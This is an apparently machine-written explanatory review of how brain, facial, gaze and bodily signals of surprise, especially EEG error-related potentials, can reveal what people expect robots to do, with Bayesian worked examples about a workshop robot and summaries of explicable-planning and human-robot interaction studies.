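# Brain and bodily signals of surprise as evidence of what people expect robots to do

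## How a person's expectations of a robot show in the brain and body

People who work beside a robot predict what it will do next, mostly without noticing. When a prediction fails, their brain activity, facial expressions, gaze and movements often change before they say anything. Researchers record and decode these changes to learn what people believe about robots, and to let a robot correct itself, explain itself or learn without waiting for an instruction.

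Suppose a mechanic asks a mobile robot to bring a wrench from a bench across the workshop. A short aisle leads straight there, but the robot takes a longer route because its arm sticks out and might hit the aisle wall. The mechanic, who has never thought about the arm, stops work, frowns, and looks from the robot to the empty aisle. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) use a grid to illustrate nearly the same case, and their terms fit this example well.

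### The robot's plan and the person's model of it

A *human mental model* of a robot is what a person believes about the robot's abilities, goals and knowledge. The person uses this model to predict what the robot will do. The mechanic's model leaves out only the arm's reach. An *expectation violation* is a robot's action, or failure to act, that differs from what the model predicted. The detour is one example, and staying put after the request would have been another.

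*Explicability* is how closely a robot's plan matches the plan the person expected. Sreedharan and colleagues base the score on the distance D(π, π′) between the robot's plan π and the nearest expected plan π′, with a greater distance giving a lower score. Two other papers use simpler measures. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) uses the share of a plan's actions that people can connect to some task. In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues had people mark each action as explicable or not, then divided the number of explicable actions by the length of the plan. In their example, a car turns left into a parking spot, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. Two of the three actions make sense to an onlooker, so the plan scores two thirds.

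A robot can raise its score by doing what the person expects, but the expected plan may be inefficient or impossible for it. It can instead explain its own plan by correcting the person's mental model until the plan makes sense in it, which is called *model reconciliation*. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Someone who doesn't know this expects Fetch to pick up a block, move and put the block down, so the tucking seems wasteful. Adding one fact to the person's model, that moving requires a tucked arm, makes the robot's plan optimal in that model too.

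The explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, the same plan looks wrong again, this time because it seems to be missing a step. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore also describe a longer explanation that still works after any further corrections to the person's beliefs. Which explanation a robot should give depends on what the person believes.

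### Why the robot needs evidence

The robot has no direct access to those beliefs. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that it did in order to concentrate on computing explanations, but they acknowledged that a real robot would have to learn the person's model. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes how a robot that doesn't know the model can instead give an explanation that works for several candidate models at once. The drawback, presumably, is that this explanation tells people some things they already knew.

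The robot could ask the mechanic what they expect. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2017) counts direct questions as a form of sensing, but warns that making people supply information constantly can add a lot to their mental load. If the robot asked before every trip, answering would soon be more trouble for the mechanic than fetching the wrench. Explaining everything unasked would be no better, because constant information can overwhelm and distract people, as *Beyond Overt Reactions* (Ngo, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) notes in a study of self-driving cars.

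People also do not always complain when a robot makes a mistake. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) had 40 people each hold six scripted conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. The robot sometimes interrupted, said too much or too little, or made irrelevant remarks. After each exchange, the participants pressed a button to record whether they thought the robot had made a mistake. Seventeen other people then watched 20 silent clips of these participants and tried to spot the mistakes. When a participant had marked a mistake, on average half of the viewers recognized it, the same as would be expected from guessing.

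The researchers conclude that people who notice a robot's mistake often don't show it. The raters heard no sound, so they would have missed any spoken protest, and the researchers wonder whether the button made other feedback feel unnecessary. Still, the result suggests that neither a neutral face nor a lack of complaint means a person missed the mistake. A robot that reads only faces will miss a good deal of what people notice, which is one reason for interest in brain signals.

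*Implicit feedback* is information about a robot's behavior that a person gives off without intending to instruct the robot. The robot can treat it as evidence about the person's mental model, for instance through Bayesian updating, which revises the probability of each candidate belief as evidence comes in. It can also use the feedback for *reward shaping*, which guides or speeds up learning by adding extra reward, here derived from human reactions, to the task reward.

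### The signals and how researchers record them

*Electroencephalography* (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Studies of human-robot collaboration have used between 7 and 64 electrodes. The response to a single event is tiny compared with the rest of the recording, which includes blinks, muscle activity and interference from nearby equipment. Researchers therefore repeat the event many times and average the recordings, and the wave that remains is an *event-related potential*. If the noise is random and unrelated to the event, averaging N repetitions reduces it by a factor of √N, so 100 repetitions reduce it to a tenth.

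An *error-related potential* (ErrP) is an EEG response to an error or unexpected outcome that a person causes or observes. It consists of a few peaks, most of them within half a second of the event. The response is involuntary, as Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026) stress in their review *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*. A *passive brain-computer interface* decodes such activity while the person works on a task.

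The term "error-related potential" is a little misleading. Alimardani and Hiraki (2020), in *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction*, attribute the response to any mismatch with expectation. Fava, Villani and Sabattini, in *Error-related potentials in EEG signals*, attribute it to an unexpected action by whoever or whatever the person is interacting with. By either description, a robot that took an unexpected detour could trigger the response even if it made no mistake.

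Researchers usually measure facial expressions in *facial action units*, which are part of a standard coding of visible muscle movements. Unit 4, for example, is a lowered brow, and unit 26 is a dropped jaw. Software such as OpenFace estimates the strength of each unit in every frame of a video. Camera position matters a lot. Ngo and colleagues filmed people in a driving simulator from three angles but analyzed only the view from the steering wheel, because the other cameras missed part of the face. Some of their 30 participants reacted only slightly or not at all.

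An eye tracker films the eyes, usually under infrared light, and uses the pupil and the light's reflection to work out where the person is looking. It can also measure the pupil's width, which tends to increase with surprise. The mechanic's glance from the robot to the aisle and back would be the most informative measurement, because it would indicate the route the mechanic had in mind, which a brain response would not.

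Microphones record speech, including tone and silences. People can say what went wrong, but many vocal reactions are just sounds. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), participants responded to the mistakes of a sorter called Laundrobot by laughing, saying "oh" and "ok", touching their faces and pointing. The same paper cites an earlier experiment with a grocery-unpacking robot in which no two people reacted to the same error in the same way.

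Pauses and startle movements can also be signs of surprise. Video and motion sensors can record a sudden flinch or a hand that stops halfway through a reach, and electrodes on the skin can pick up the muscle activity directly. A pause is easy to time but hard to interpret, since the mechanic may have stopped because of the robot or to think about the engine.

### Judging a detector

*Onset* is the moment when the unexpected event becomes perceptible. In the workshop, onset is roughly when the robot rolls past the mouth of the aisle. The robot's software selected the detour earlier, but nobody could see that. If the mechanic looks up late, onset comes even later.

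Many decoders require the onset time of the event that may have caused a reaction. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) uses EEG from 12 people who watched a robot. The recordings are cut into two-second windows aligned to a known event, each labelled by whether the robot had made an error. *Single-trial decoding* means deciding from one such window, without averaging over repetitions, whether a reaction occurred. A working robot needs this because it can't repeat an action a hundred times to measure a person's reaction. In a laboratory, the computer that triggers the robot's error can also log the time, but Alimardani and Hiraki note that outside the laboratory the time is often unknown, and that the delay of the response varies between people and tasks.

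Two numbers describe how well a detector works. The *hit rate* is the share of real reactions it catches, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of uneventful moments it wrongly flags. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can be misleading when surprises are rare. Say the robot makes 100 trips and 20 of them surprise the mechanic. A detector that never fires is right 80% of the time. A detector that catches 14 of the 20 surprises and wrongly flags 16 of the 80 ordinary trips is more useful, but it is right only 78% of the time.

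*Balanced accuracy* avoids this by averaging the accuracy on error trials and the accuracy on correct trials. The silent detector gets 0% on error trials and 100% on correct trials, so it scores 50%, which is chance for two classes no matter how rare errors are. The working detector gets 70% and 80%, so it scores 75%.

Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and found average detection accuracies between 54% and 87.2%. Robot mistakes typically made up 20–35% of the trials, so a detector that never flagged a mistake would still have a plain accuracy of 65–80%. An accuracy of 70% could therefore be respectable or worthless, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

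Balanced accuracy can also be misleading when surprises are rare, because most alarms may be false. If only 50 trips in 1,000 are surprising, the working detector above raises 35 correct alarms and 190 false ones. Its balanced accuracy is still 75%, but fewer than one alarm in six is correct.

### What a reaction may mean

Even a perfect detector would show only that the mechanic reacted, not why. The robot may have failed, for example by dropping the wrench or bringing a screwdriver. In that case, the mechanic was right about what should have happened, and the robot should change what it does.

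Another possibility is that the robot acted correctly but unexpectedly, as it did on the detour. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a self-driving car that changes lanes with a sharp, precisely calculated move. This may be the best move for a car with superior sensing and steering, but it alarms a passenger who assumes the car has only a human driver's abilities. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a toddler who astonishes onlookers by playing the best possible chess move. The remedy is to explain the action, or to choose a more familiar plan if it doesn't take too much extra time or effort. If the robot treated the mechanic's frown as a sign of failure, it would learn to use the aisle and eventually drive its arm into the wall.

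The mechanic may also have expected the action and disliked it. After a week of detours, the route no longer surprises the mechanic, but they still frown because it wastes time. Explaining the detour won't help, because the mechanic already expects it. The robot lacks information about what the mechanic wants, and it may need a different route or arm position.

Knowing which emotion a person felt doesn't identify which of these causes produced it. Ngo and colleagues set out to provoke surprise, confusion and frustration separately with a car's music player, food ordering and alerts. One of their surprises was an alert that came early but soon proved justified, so the system was right. Another was a song by an artist whose name resembled the one requested, which was a mistake by the system. In the frustration condition, the system kept refusing to play the artist participants wanted and tuned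 to channels with no music. Participants rated this as more frustrating than the behavior meant to confuse them, but about equally unexpected, so it is not a clean case of something expected and disliked. Facial movements differed on average between the three conditions, which is useful for choosing a response, but a surprised face doesn't show whether the person or the machine was mistaken.

Most experiments stage only robot failures. All 13 studies in the review by Achanccaray and colleagues took place in laboratories, and in seven of them the researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes at random. Ngo and colleagues found that datasets of facial and bodily reactions to robots similarly serve mainly to distinguish failure from no failure. Researchers also usually decide what counts as a failure. *Should robots display what they hear?* points out that a technical error may seem entirely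 appropriate to the person interacting with the robot, in which case the data include a failure that did not violate the person's expectations.

In one experiment that Achanccaray and colleagues review, people guided a robot arm by hand while its controller steered away from singularities, positions in which an arm loses the ability to move in some direction. The avoidance maneuvers produced detectable error-related potentials (ErrPs) even though the controller was working correctly. Participants preferred the maneuver that made the arm more predictable, and their brain responses to it were weaker.

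## Inferring what a person expected from a detected reaction

Suppose the robot detects the mechanic's reaction to the detour. To infer what the mechanic believed, the robot needs a list of things the mechanic might believe about it. It can then work out which of those beliefs would have made the detour surprising, and use Bayes' rule to calculate how much more weight to give them.

### Bayes' rule for a single reaction

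Call the candidate mental models M₁, M₂ and so on. Each one predicts what the robot will do, and so implies whether a given action *a* would surprise the person. Before acting, the robot assigns each model a probability P(Mᵢ). If the detector then fires, an event written *d*, the new probability is

P(Mᵢ | d, a) = P(d | Mᵢ, a) × P(Mᵢ) / Σⱼ P(d | Mⱼ, a) × P(Mⱼ)

P(d | Mᵢ, a) is the chance that the detector fires if the person holds model Mᵢ and the robot takes action a. If we assume for now that every surprise produces a reaction and nothing else does, this chance is the detector's hit rate for models that make the action surprising and its false-alarm rate for models that don't.

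Take two equally likely models of the mechanic. In the *unaware* model, the mechanic doesn't know that the arm sticks out and expects the robot to use the aisle. In the *aware* model, the mechanic knows about the arm and expects the detour. The detector has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, and it fires. The probability of the unaware model rises from 0.5 to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

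If the detector fires again on a second detour, and the two detections are independent given the mechanic's model, the probability rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94.

With a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4, one detection gives the unaware model a probability of only 0.60, and two give it 0.69. The robot would need seven detections in a row to get past 0.94. Each detection multiplies the odds of the unaware model by the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate, which is 4 for the better detector and 1.5 for the worse one. Balanced accuracy doesn't determine this ratio. A detector with a hit rate of 0.65 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 has the same balanced accuracy as the better detector, 80%, but its ratio is 13, so one detection gives 0.93.

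If the unaware model has a low starting probability, its probability remains low after a detection, just as most alarms are false when surprises are rare. A detection by the 0.8/0.2 detector raises the probability of the unaware model from 0.05 to only 0.17.

### When the detector stays silent

The absence of a reaction is also evidence. The calculation is the same, but it uses one minus the hit rate (the chance of a miss) and one minus the false-alarm rate in place of the original rates. If the 0.8/0.2 detector finds no reaction, the probability of the unaware model falls from 0.5 to 0.2. With the 0.6/0.4 detector, it falls only to 0.4.

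These figures are too optimistic because they are based on a surprised person always reacting, and people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it, as in the Furhat experiment. If the mechanic shows only half of their surprises, the 0.8/0.2 detector fires on 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of surprising detours. The probability that a detour surprised the mechanic is then 0.71 instead of 0.80 after a detection, and 0.38 instead of 0.20 after no detection. The lack of a detection also isn't evidence of what the mechanic expected if they were looking at the engine, so the robot would have to check that they saw the detour.

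### Where the numbers come from

The calculation needs a list of models, a prediction of surprise from each, and the detector's error rates.

A designer can write the models by hand. Kulkarni and colleagues did this, reasoning that factories and households usually have clear norms for how to do a task. A designer can also list the facts about the robot that a person might not know and build one model for every combination. With *k* facts there are 2ᵏ models, so four facts give 16 and 20 give more than a million.

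*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) suggests predicting surprise with a common formula in which a person considers a plan less likely the more it costs: P(plan | M) ∝ e^(−β × cost). A higher β means the person thinks the robot sticks more strictly to low-cost plans. Suppose an unaware mechanic thinks the aisle takes two minutes and the detour five. With β = 1, the mechanic gives the detour a probability of about 5% and is surprised to see the robot take it. With β = 0.2, the probability is 35%, and the mechanic would hardly be surprised.

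Under this formula, surprise also depends on what else the robot could have done. If there were a second two-minute route, the probability of the detour would fall from about 5% to 2%, because the robot would have passed up two good options instead of one. This seems intuitively right, but the paper doesn't test whether people's surprise follows the formula.

The robot has to know how often its detector is wrong, and those error rates have to be measured. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes the general approach of treating human behavior as evidence about a hidden internal state, mainly what the person wants. It assumes that people choose their actions more or less rationally, so the robot can estimate how likely each action is under each hypothesis. That assumption doesn't cover involuntary brain responses, because people don't choose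 them.

Wirth, Toth and Arvaneh (2023), in *Bayesian learning from multi-way EEG feedback for robot navigation and target identification*, made this kind of inference from recorded brain signals. Ten adults had watched a cursor, standing in for a robot, move along nine squares toward a visible target, sometimes in the wrong direction. A decoder sorted each EEG response into one of four classes: the cursor had moved closer, reached the target, moved further away, or stepped off the target. The researchers tabulated how often the decoder confused these classes for each person and used the table as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. A move from square 5 to square 6, for example, is a move closer if the target is at 7, 8 or 9, and a move further away if it is at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each decoded response therefore shifts the probabilities of all nine squares.

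They then ran simulations in which a robot that wasn't given the target's location received recorded responses from eight of the participants. A strategy that relied only on the latest response found the target in 55% of runs on the nine-square line and 6% on a grid of 400 squares. The Bayesian strategy, on its most cautious setting, found it in 98% of runs on both. On the line, the most cautious setting took about three times as many steps as the least cautious one.

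So a robot can use Bayes' rule to infer a lot from an unreliable decoder if it can keep collecting responses. But the hidden quantity here was where the person wanted the cursor to go, and beliefs about a robot are harder to infer.

### Models that predict the same surprise

The workshop example could include a third candidate, the *wide-aisle* model, in which the mechanic knows that the arm sticks out but thinks the aisle has room for it. The detour is surprising in this model too. If all three models start out equally likely and the 0.8/0.2 detector fires, the unaware and wide-aisle models each rise to 0.44 and the aware model falls to 0.11. Further detours can rule out the aware model, but they can't separate the other two, even with a better detector, because every detection multiplies both probabilities by the same number.

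The distinction matters because one mechanic needs an explanation about the arm and the other needs one about the width of the aisle.

The robot needs an action that would surprise either an unaware mechanic or one who merely misjudged the aisle, but not both. Suppose it goes around a gap between two shelves that is wide enough for its base but plainly too narrow for its arm. Only the unaware mechanic would be surprised. If the detector registers no surprise, the probability of the wide-aisle model rises to 0.67 and the other two models end up at 0.17 each. Often it would be easier to ask the mechanic, because the robot may have to go out of its way to perform such a test, and the test may itself be puzzling.

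A decoder that distinguishes kinds of surprise might also help infer what a person expected. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials in HRI* (Rihet, Saleem and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for an experiment in which a person directs a robot to pick up cubes from a four-by-four grid. Some positions are visible only to the person and some only to the robot. The robot sometimes picks a cube of the wrong color (a misinterpretation) or one that the person can't see (a failure to take the person's perspective). The researchers plan to test whether a decoder can tell the brain responses to these two errors apart. If it can, a single reaction could distinguish between models of what the person expected that a yes-or-no detector can't tell apart.

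### Dislike that looks like surprise

The calculation so far has assumed that only surprise sets off the detector. *Learning User Preferences for Trajectories from Brain Signals* (2019) gives a reason to doubt this. Participants watched pairs of movements by a robotic arm, then read a statement, which could be wrong, about which movement was better. The researchers could infer which movement each person preferred about as well from EEG as from button presses. A wrong statement is unexpected as well as disagreeable, so some of this signal was presumably surprise. But the EEG recorded during the movements, before any statement, also contained information about people's preferences.

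Suppose half of the mechanics who expect the detour resent it, and resentment sets off the detector as often as surprise does. Under the aware model, the detector then fires 50% of the time instead of 20%. A detection therefore raises the probability of the unaware model from 0.5 to only 0.62, instead of 0.80.

The robot could add a candidate model for a mechanic who expects the detour and dislikes it, but this model predicts the same detections as the one for a mechanic who doesn't know about the arm. Telling the mechanic about the arm might help distinguish the two cases. A mechanic who didn't know should then react less to later detours, while one who already knew and was annoyed will probably stay annoyed.

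### Repeated reactions

The figure of 0.94 for two detections holds only if they are independent, and they usually won't be, because the mechanic learns from the first detour. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) allows for this by discounting repeated inexplicable behavior, on the hypothesis that people are less surprised when they see similar behavior again.

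Suppose an unaware mechanic has a 50% chance of working out the reason for the detour after seeing it once. If the 0.8/0.2 detector fires on both trips, the probability that the mechanic was unaware at the start is 0.91, slightly below the 0.94 calculated by assuming independence. But the probability that they were still unaware during the second trip is only 0.73. If the detector fires only on the first trip, a robot that assumes independence returns to a probability of 0.5 that the mechanic started out unaware, because the two results cancel out. Allowing for learning raises that probability to 0.71, because a mechanic who had learned the reason would probably stop reacting.

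*Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) presents a method for tracking such changes. In its main example, a person supervises a robot that retrieves four valuables, A to D, from a burning building. The supervisor expects the robot to take the shortest route, which collects D first. But the robot is sensitive to heat, so it collects C first to avoid a long corridor near the fire. The supervisor now infers that the robot avoids fire and expects it to keep doing so. The robot's most efficient plan would then take a short passage beside the fire to reach A, which would confuse the supervisor. Under an *active explicable plan*, the robot goes around the passage instead, which is slightly less efficient but fits what the supervisor has just learned.

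The robot keeps a probability b(M) for each model the person might hold and revises it after every action it takes:

bₜ(M) ∝ Σ_M′ bₜ₋₁(M′) × Σ_R P(M | M′, R) × P(R) × P(aₜ | R)

Here M′ is the person's model before the action aₜ, and R is a temporary model of the robot that would account for that action. The term P(aₜ | R) is higher for temporary models under which the action makes sense. The term P(M | M′, R) describes how someone who held M′ updates their model after seeing evidence for R. In Hanni and Zhang's example, a person who thinks a robot can only walk sees it fly. Only temporary models in which the robot can fly are consistent with this, so the person's model shifts toward them. The robot chooses a plan by weighing the plan's cost against how well each action fits the person's model at that moment.

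They tested the method on simulated block-stacking problems with 16 candidate models. Over ten problems, the simulated person's belief moved only gradually toward the robot's true model, because every model had at least one plan that began with the observed action. Adding noise of up to 40% to the observations slowed this movement further but didn't reverse it. In four sample problems, the active plans had costs of 4, 6, 8 and 8, compared with 6, 7, 10 and 9 for plans that assumed fixed expectations.

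They also showed 60 people a taxi's schedule one pickup at a time. Distant guests paid double, and the researchers said it was early morning to suggest light traffic, although traffic was in fact heavy. Each person saw one of three schedules:

| Schedule | Payoff | Explicability score | What participants came to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the taxi | 5.2 | 0.123 | Mixed views of the traffic |
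| Explicable, assuming fixed expectations | −2.4 | 0.161 | Light traffic, which was wrong |
| Active explicable | 4.2 | 0.143 | Heavy traffic, which was right |

The schedule that matched people's expectations most closely earned the least and confirmed their mistake. The active schedule began with the nearest of the distant guests and then took three nearby ones, which led people to the right conclusion with a modest loss in earnings. The study shows that expectations can change during a plan, but with only 20 people per schedule and one schedule of each kind, it gives little idea of how fast they change in general.

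Hanni and Zhang asked participants after every pickup what they believed, but their method takes no input from the person. It assumes that the person sees every action and reasons roughly as the formula describes. When this assumption fails, detected reactions could correct the method's estimates. At each step, the robot would multiply bₜ₋₁(M′) by the probability under M′ of the detected reaction, or of the lack of one, before applying the change of mind. The simulations by Wirth and colleagues did not face this problem because they drew each response at random from recordings of the same kind of move, so a simulated person never got used to anything.

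A much simpler method assumes that people learn from a single example. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) represent a person's mental model by listing, for each robot action, the actions the person expects next. When the robot is about to do something that isn't on the list, it explains itself and adds the action. In their survey of 33 people, who read about a kitchen robot's odd behavior, each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. The robot predicts surprise but doesn't check whether the person is surprised. If a person reacted to the same sequence a second time, that would suggest the robot had added the action to the list too early.

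### What the person expected instead

A reaction shows that the person did not expect what happened, but it usually gives little information about what they did expect. Suppose there are ten possible routes to the bench, and the robot considers it equally likely that the mechanic expects each one. The detector fires 80% of the time when the mechanic is surprised and 20% of the time when he or she is not. If the robot takes one route and the detector fires, the probability that the mechanic expected that route falls from 10% to about 3%, while the probability of each other route rises from 10% to only about 11%. No detection would have been more useful here, because it would have raised the probability of the route taken to about 31%.

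The mechanic's actual belief may also be missing from the robot's list of models. Bayes' rule can't show this, because it only divides probability among the listed models, and the robot may become confident in whichever wrong model fits best. Hanni and Zhang avoid the problem by assuming that the person's model is always on the list.

People, too, can realize that none of their explanations fits. Sreedharan and colleagues represent this with an extra hypothesis, M⁰, which stands for "the robot works in some way I haven't thought of" and gives every possible behavior the same small probability. Suppose the mechanic is 95% sure of a model that gives the detour a 1% chance, and assigns the remaining 5% to M⁰, which gives each of the ten routes a 10% chance. After the detour, the probability of M⁰ rises to 34%. The mechanic now has serious doubts about the old model but no replacement for it.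 They may decide that the aisle is blocked, that the robot is lost or that it is broken, and their reaction looks the same whichever they choose. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a robot that works with the same person for a long time may need a way to identify these new hypotheses.

A signal that comes before the robot acts could be more specific than a reaction to its mistake. Ehrlich, Dean-Leon and colleagues (2023), in *Human-robot collaborative task planning using anticipatory brain responses*, studied a slow brain wave that builds up while a person waits for something they expect. Twelve people took turns with an industrial robot arm to trace a path across a grid, following rules for when control should pass between person and robot. In the 11 usable recordings, the researchers found signs that people were anticipating a handover, and could decode them from single trials. Unlike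 a reaction to a mistake, such a signal indicates who the person thinks should act next.

### A robot that treated stress as a penalty

The Arizona State University group that developed explicable planning also built a system that used brain signals, described in *Alternative Modes of Interaction in Proximal Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017). They designed it for factories, where employers could build electrodes into safety helmets. The person wore an Emotiv EPOC+, a commercial EEG headset, and the system used its signals in two ways.

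One part searched raw EEG from four electrodes at the front of the head for brief events. It extracted features from the signal and classified them with a support vector machine that the researchers had trained on labelled recordings. Each type of event triggered a command to the robot. In a demonstration, a person stopped the robot's arm by blinking. The blink worked as a control signal, but it was a deliberate instruction and doesn't reveal what the person expected the robot to do.

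The researchers also tried to detect surprise in another task, in which the robot used lettered blocks to spell a word chosen by the person and sometimes picked the wrong letter. They looked for the P300, an event-related potential that the brain produces in response to unusual events, and reported "mixed results". They attributed these to the headset, which has no electrodes over the central area of the head where the P300 appears, and began switching to other equipment. They also said that perhaps the biggest obstacle to using such signals widely is the need to know exactly when an event happened.

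The other part of the system measured slower changes in mood. Emotiv's software produced scores for excitement, stress, engagement, attention and meditation. The researchers combined excitement as a positive signal and stress as a negative one into a human reward, Rᴴ. The robot's total reward was R = Rᵀ + Rᴴ, where Rᵀ is the reward for the task.

The experiment used six colored blocks on a table. The robot had to build a tower of three and treated all the blocks as interchangeable, but the person needed one particular block for something else. The robot first learned the task in simulation, without a person. It used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation. After about 800 rounds, it could build the tower in the minimum of five steps. It then continued learning with the person present. Whenever it used the block the person needed, the person's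 stress was supposed to rise, which would lower the reward and steer the robot toward other blocks.

The researchers reported that the robot began to explore new policies in response to stress but still had trouble settling on one. They called early trials with fellow graduate students promising but gave no figures. They were still preparing a controlled evaluation, so the paper doesn't establish that the method worked.

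Even if it had, the robot would have learned which block to avoid but nothing about what the person believed. The person might have thought that the robot knew whose block it was, or that it couldn't tell the blocks apart, and the reward would be the same either way. The system also attributed any stress during an action to that action, so stress about something else would have penalized whatever the robot was doing at the time.

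In the workshop, the task reward Rᵀ could stop such a robot from learning to use the aisle only if the penalty in Rᵀ for hitting the wall outweighed the mechanic's stress.

The same system also gave people a more direct way to show the robot what they wanted. Through an augmented-reality headset, the person saw an arrow above the block the robot was about to pick up and crosses on those it would use later. If the person pinched the image of the green block to claim it, the robot changed its plan and used the orange one. Without this gesture, the robot could have learned which block the person needed only from their stress over many rounds.

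### Work since 2017

No study since then appears to have used detected brain or bodily reactions to update an explicit model of what a person believes about a robot. Wirth and colleagues used the most similar method, but they inferred a target location rather than a belief about the robot. Ehrlich and colleagues used simulated anticipation signals to teach a robot which subtasks to take on. After 17 minutes of simulated work, it chose correctly among four subtasks about 80% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* uses brain responses as a reward, as the 2017 system used stress.

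Ehrlich and Cheng (2019) built a computational model of a person who watches a robot and produces error-related potentials. They used it to simulate how people and robots adapt to each other, but did not have a robot estimate the model while it works. Research on model reconciliation has also continued without these signals. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), the robot has models of objects, the current state of the world and its own actions, labelled in terms that correspond to English words. The framework assumes that the user has a mental model of the robot, but none of the robot's three models represents it.

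A natural first step would be to repeat the taxi study with participants wearing EEG caps. Researchers could infer participants' beliefs about the traffic from their reactions to each pickup, then compare those inferences with what participants say when asked.

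## What error-related brain potentials respond to

Error-related potentials (ErrPs) are evidence about a person's mental model only if they respond to failed predictions. They might instead respond to errors, as their name suggests, or to outcomes that are worse than expected, as one influential theory implies. Experiments with robots seldom distinguish these possibilities, because the robot's action is usually wrong, unwelcome and rare at the same time. Most of the evidence that distinguishes them comes from psychology experiments without robots.

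### The averaged waveform

Researchers usually obtain the waveform by averaging the EEG after errors and subtracting the average EEG after correct actions. The classic recordings come from people making quick choices. In the flanker task, for example, a person briefly sees a row of letters such as HHSHH and presses a key to identify the middle one. The outer letters often lead people to press the wrong key.

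About 80 milliseconds after such a mistake, the voltage over the front and center of the head reaches a sharp negative peak, called the *error-related negativity*. This peak is smaller when people don't realize they made a mistake, but it still occurs. A larger positive wave, the *error positivity*, follows at 200–500 milliseconds, further back on the head. It depends much more on whether the person is aware of the error.

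People often can't tell that they were wrong until something shows them. When feedback reveals the error, a negative wave called the *feedback-related negativity* appears 200–300 milliseconds later. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, which concerns people who supervise machines, notes evidence that this wave and the one at 80 milliseconds come from the same part of the brain. This is most likely the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Someone watching a robot hasn't pressed a key, so their response has more in common with the feedback wave than with the earlier one.

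Averaging the voltage keeps only activity that rises and falls at the same moment in every trial. Researchers capture the rest by measuring the strength of brain rhythms in each trial and averaging those strengths. Achanccaray and colleagues report that errors strengthen theta activity (4–8 cycles per second) and then weaken beta activity (12–30 cycles per second).

### Whose error it was

Kim and Kirchner (2023), in *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction*, list four types of ErrP. A *response* ErrP follows a person's own mistake, and a *feedback* ErrP follows news of an error. An *observation* ErrP follows a mistake that the person watches someone or something else make. An *interaction* ErrP follows a machine's misinterpretation of the person's command, and the term originally referred to errors by brain-computer interfaces. When a mechanic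 asks a robot for a wrench and the robot drops it, the mechanic's response is an observation ErrP. If the robot misunderstands the request and brings pliers, the response is an interaction ErrP, although the mechanic is watching the robot in both cases.

Kim and Kirchner tested whether people also produce the response when they feel an error. Eight people wore an orthosis, a motorized brace, on the right arm while they bent and straightened it. In about a fifth of the movements, the orthosis pushed the wrong way for a quarter of a second. The participants pressed a button with the other hand when they felt an error, and they caught 471 of the 480. Their averaged EEG showed a negative wave at around 250 milliseconds, a positive one between 300 and 500, and another negative one at around 600. Errors that people see usually produce the same pattern.

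Pressing a button also produces brain activity, but participants took about 750 milliseconds to press it, too late to explain the first two waves. One participant repeated the experiment without a button and produced a similar waveform. A robot that guides someone's arm could therefore probably trigger an ErrP even if the person were looking elsewhere.

*Characterizing Expectation Mismatch in a Brain-Controlled Upper-Body Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* (Kumar, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) studied eight people who controlled an exoskeleton with their brain signals. They imagined reaching to make it move their arm toward an object, or imagined resting to keep it still. If they failed to sustain the right mental state, the exoskeleton did the wrong thing. Wrong and correct movements produced different averaged brain responses over the front and center of the head, and theta activity also differed.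 But the exoskeleton had acted on the signal it received, and the error may have come from a lapse in the person's concentration. Because the wrong movement violated the participant's expectation either way, the response doesn't show whether the machine needs a better decoder or the person needs more practice.

*Brain computer interface to distinguish between self and other related errors* addresses the problem of identifying whose error a person is reacting to in human-machine collaboration. If two partners carrying a heavy object end up in an awkward position, either may have caused it. A robot that detects the person's reaction but cannot identify whose action prompted it cannot determine whether to change its own behavior.

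Even the participant may not know who was at fault. In *Coordinating With a Robot Partner Affects Neural Processing Related to Action Monitoring*, Czeszumski, Gert and colleagues (2021) analyzed data from 12 people who each held one end of a frame holding a tablet, while another person or a two-armed robot held the other end. The partners tilted the tablet to move a virtual ball around a circular track. The software knocked the ball outward every four seconds on average. Participants weren't told why, so they could have blamed themselves or their partner.

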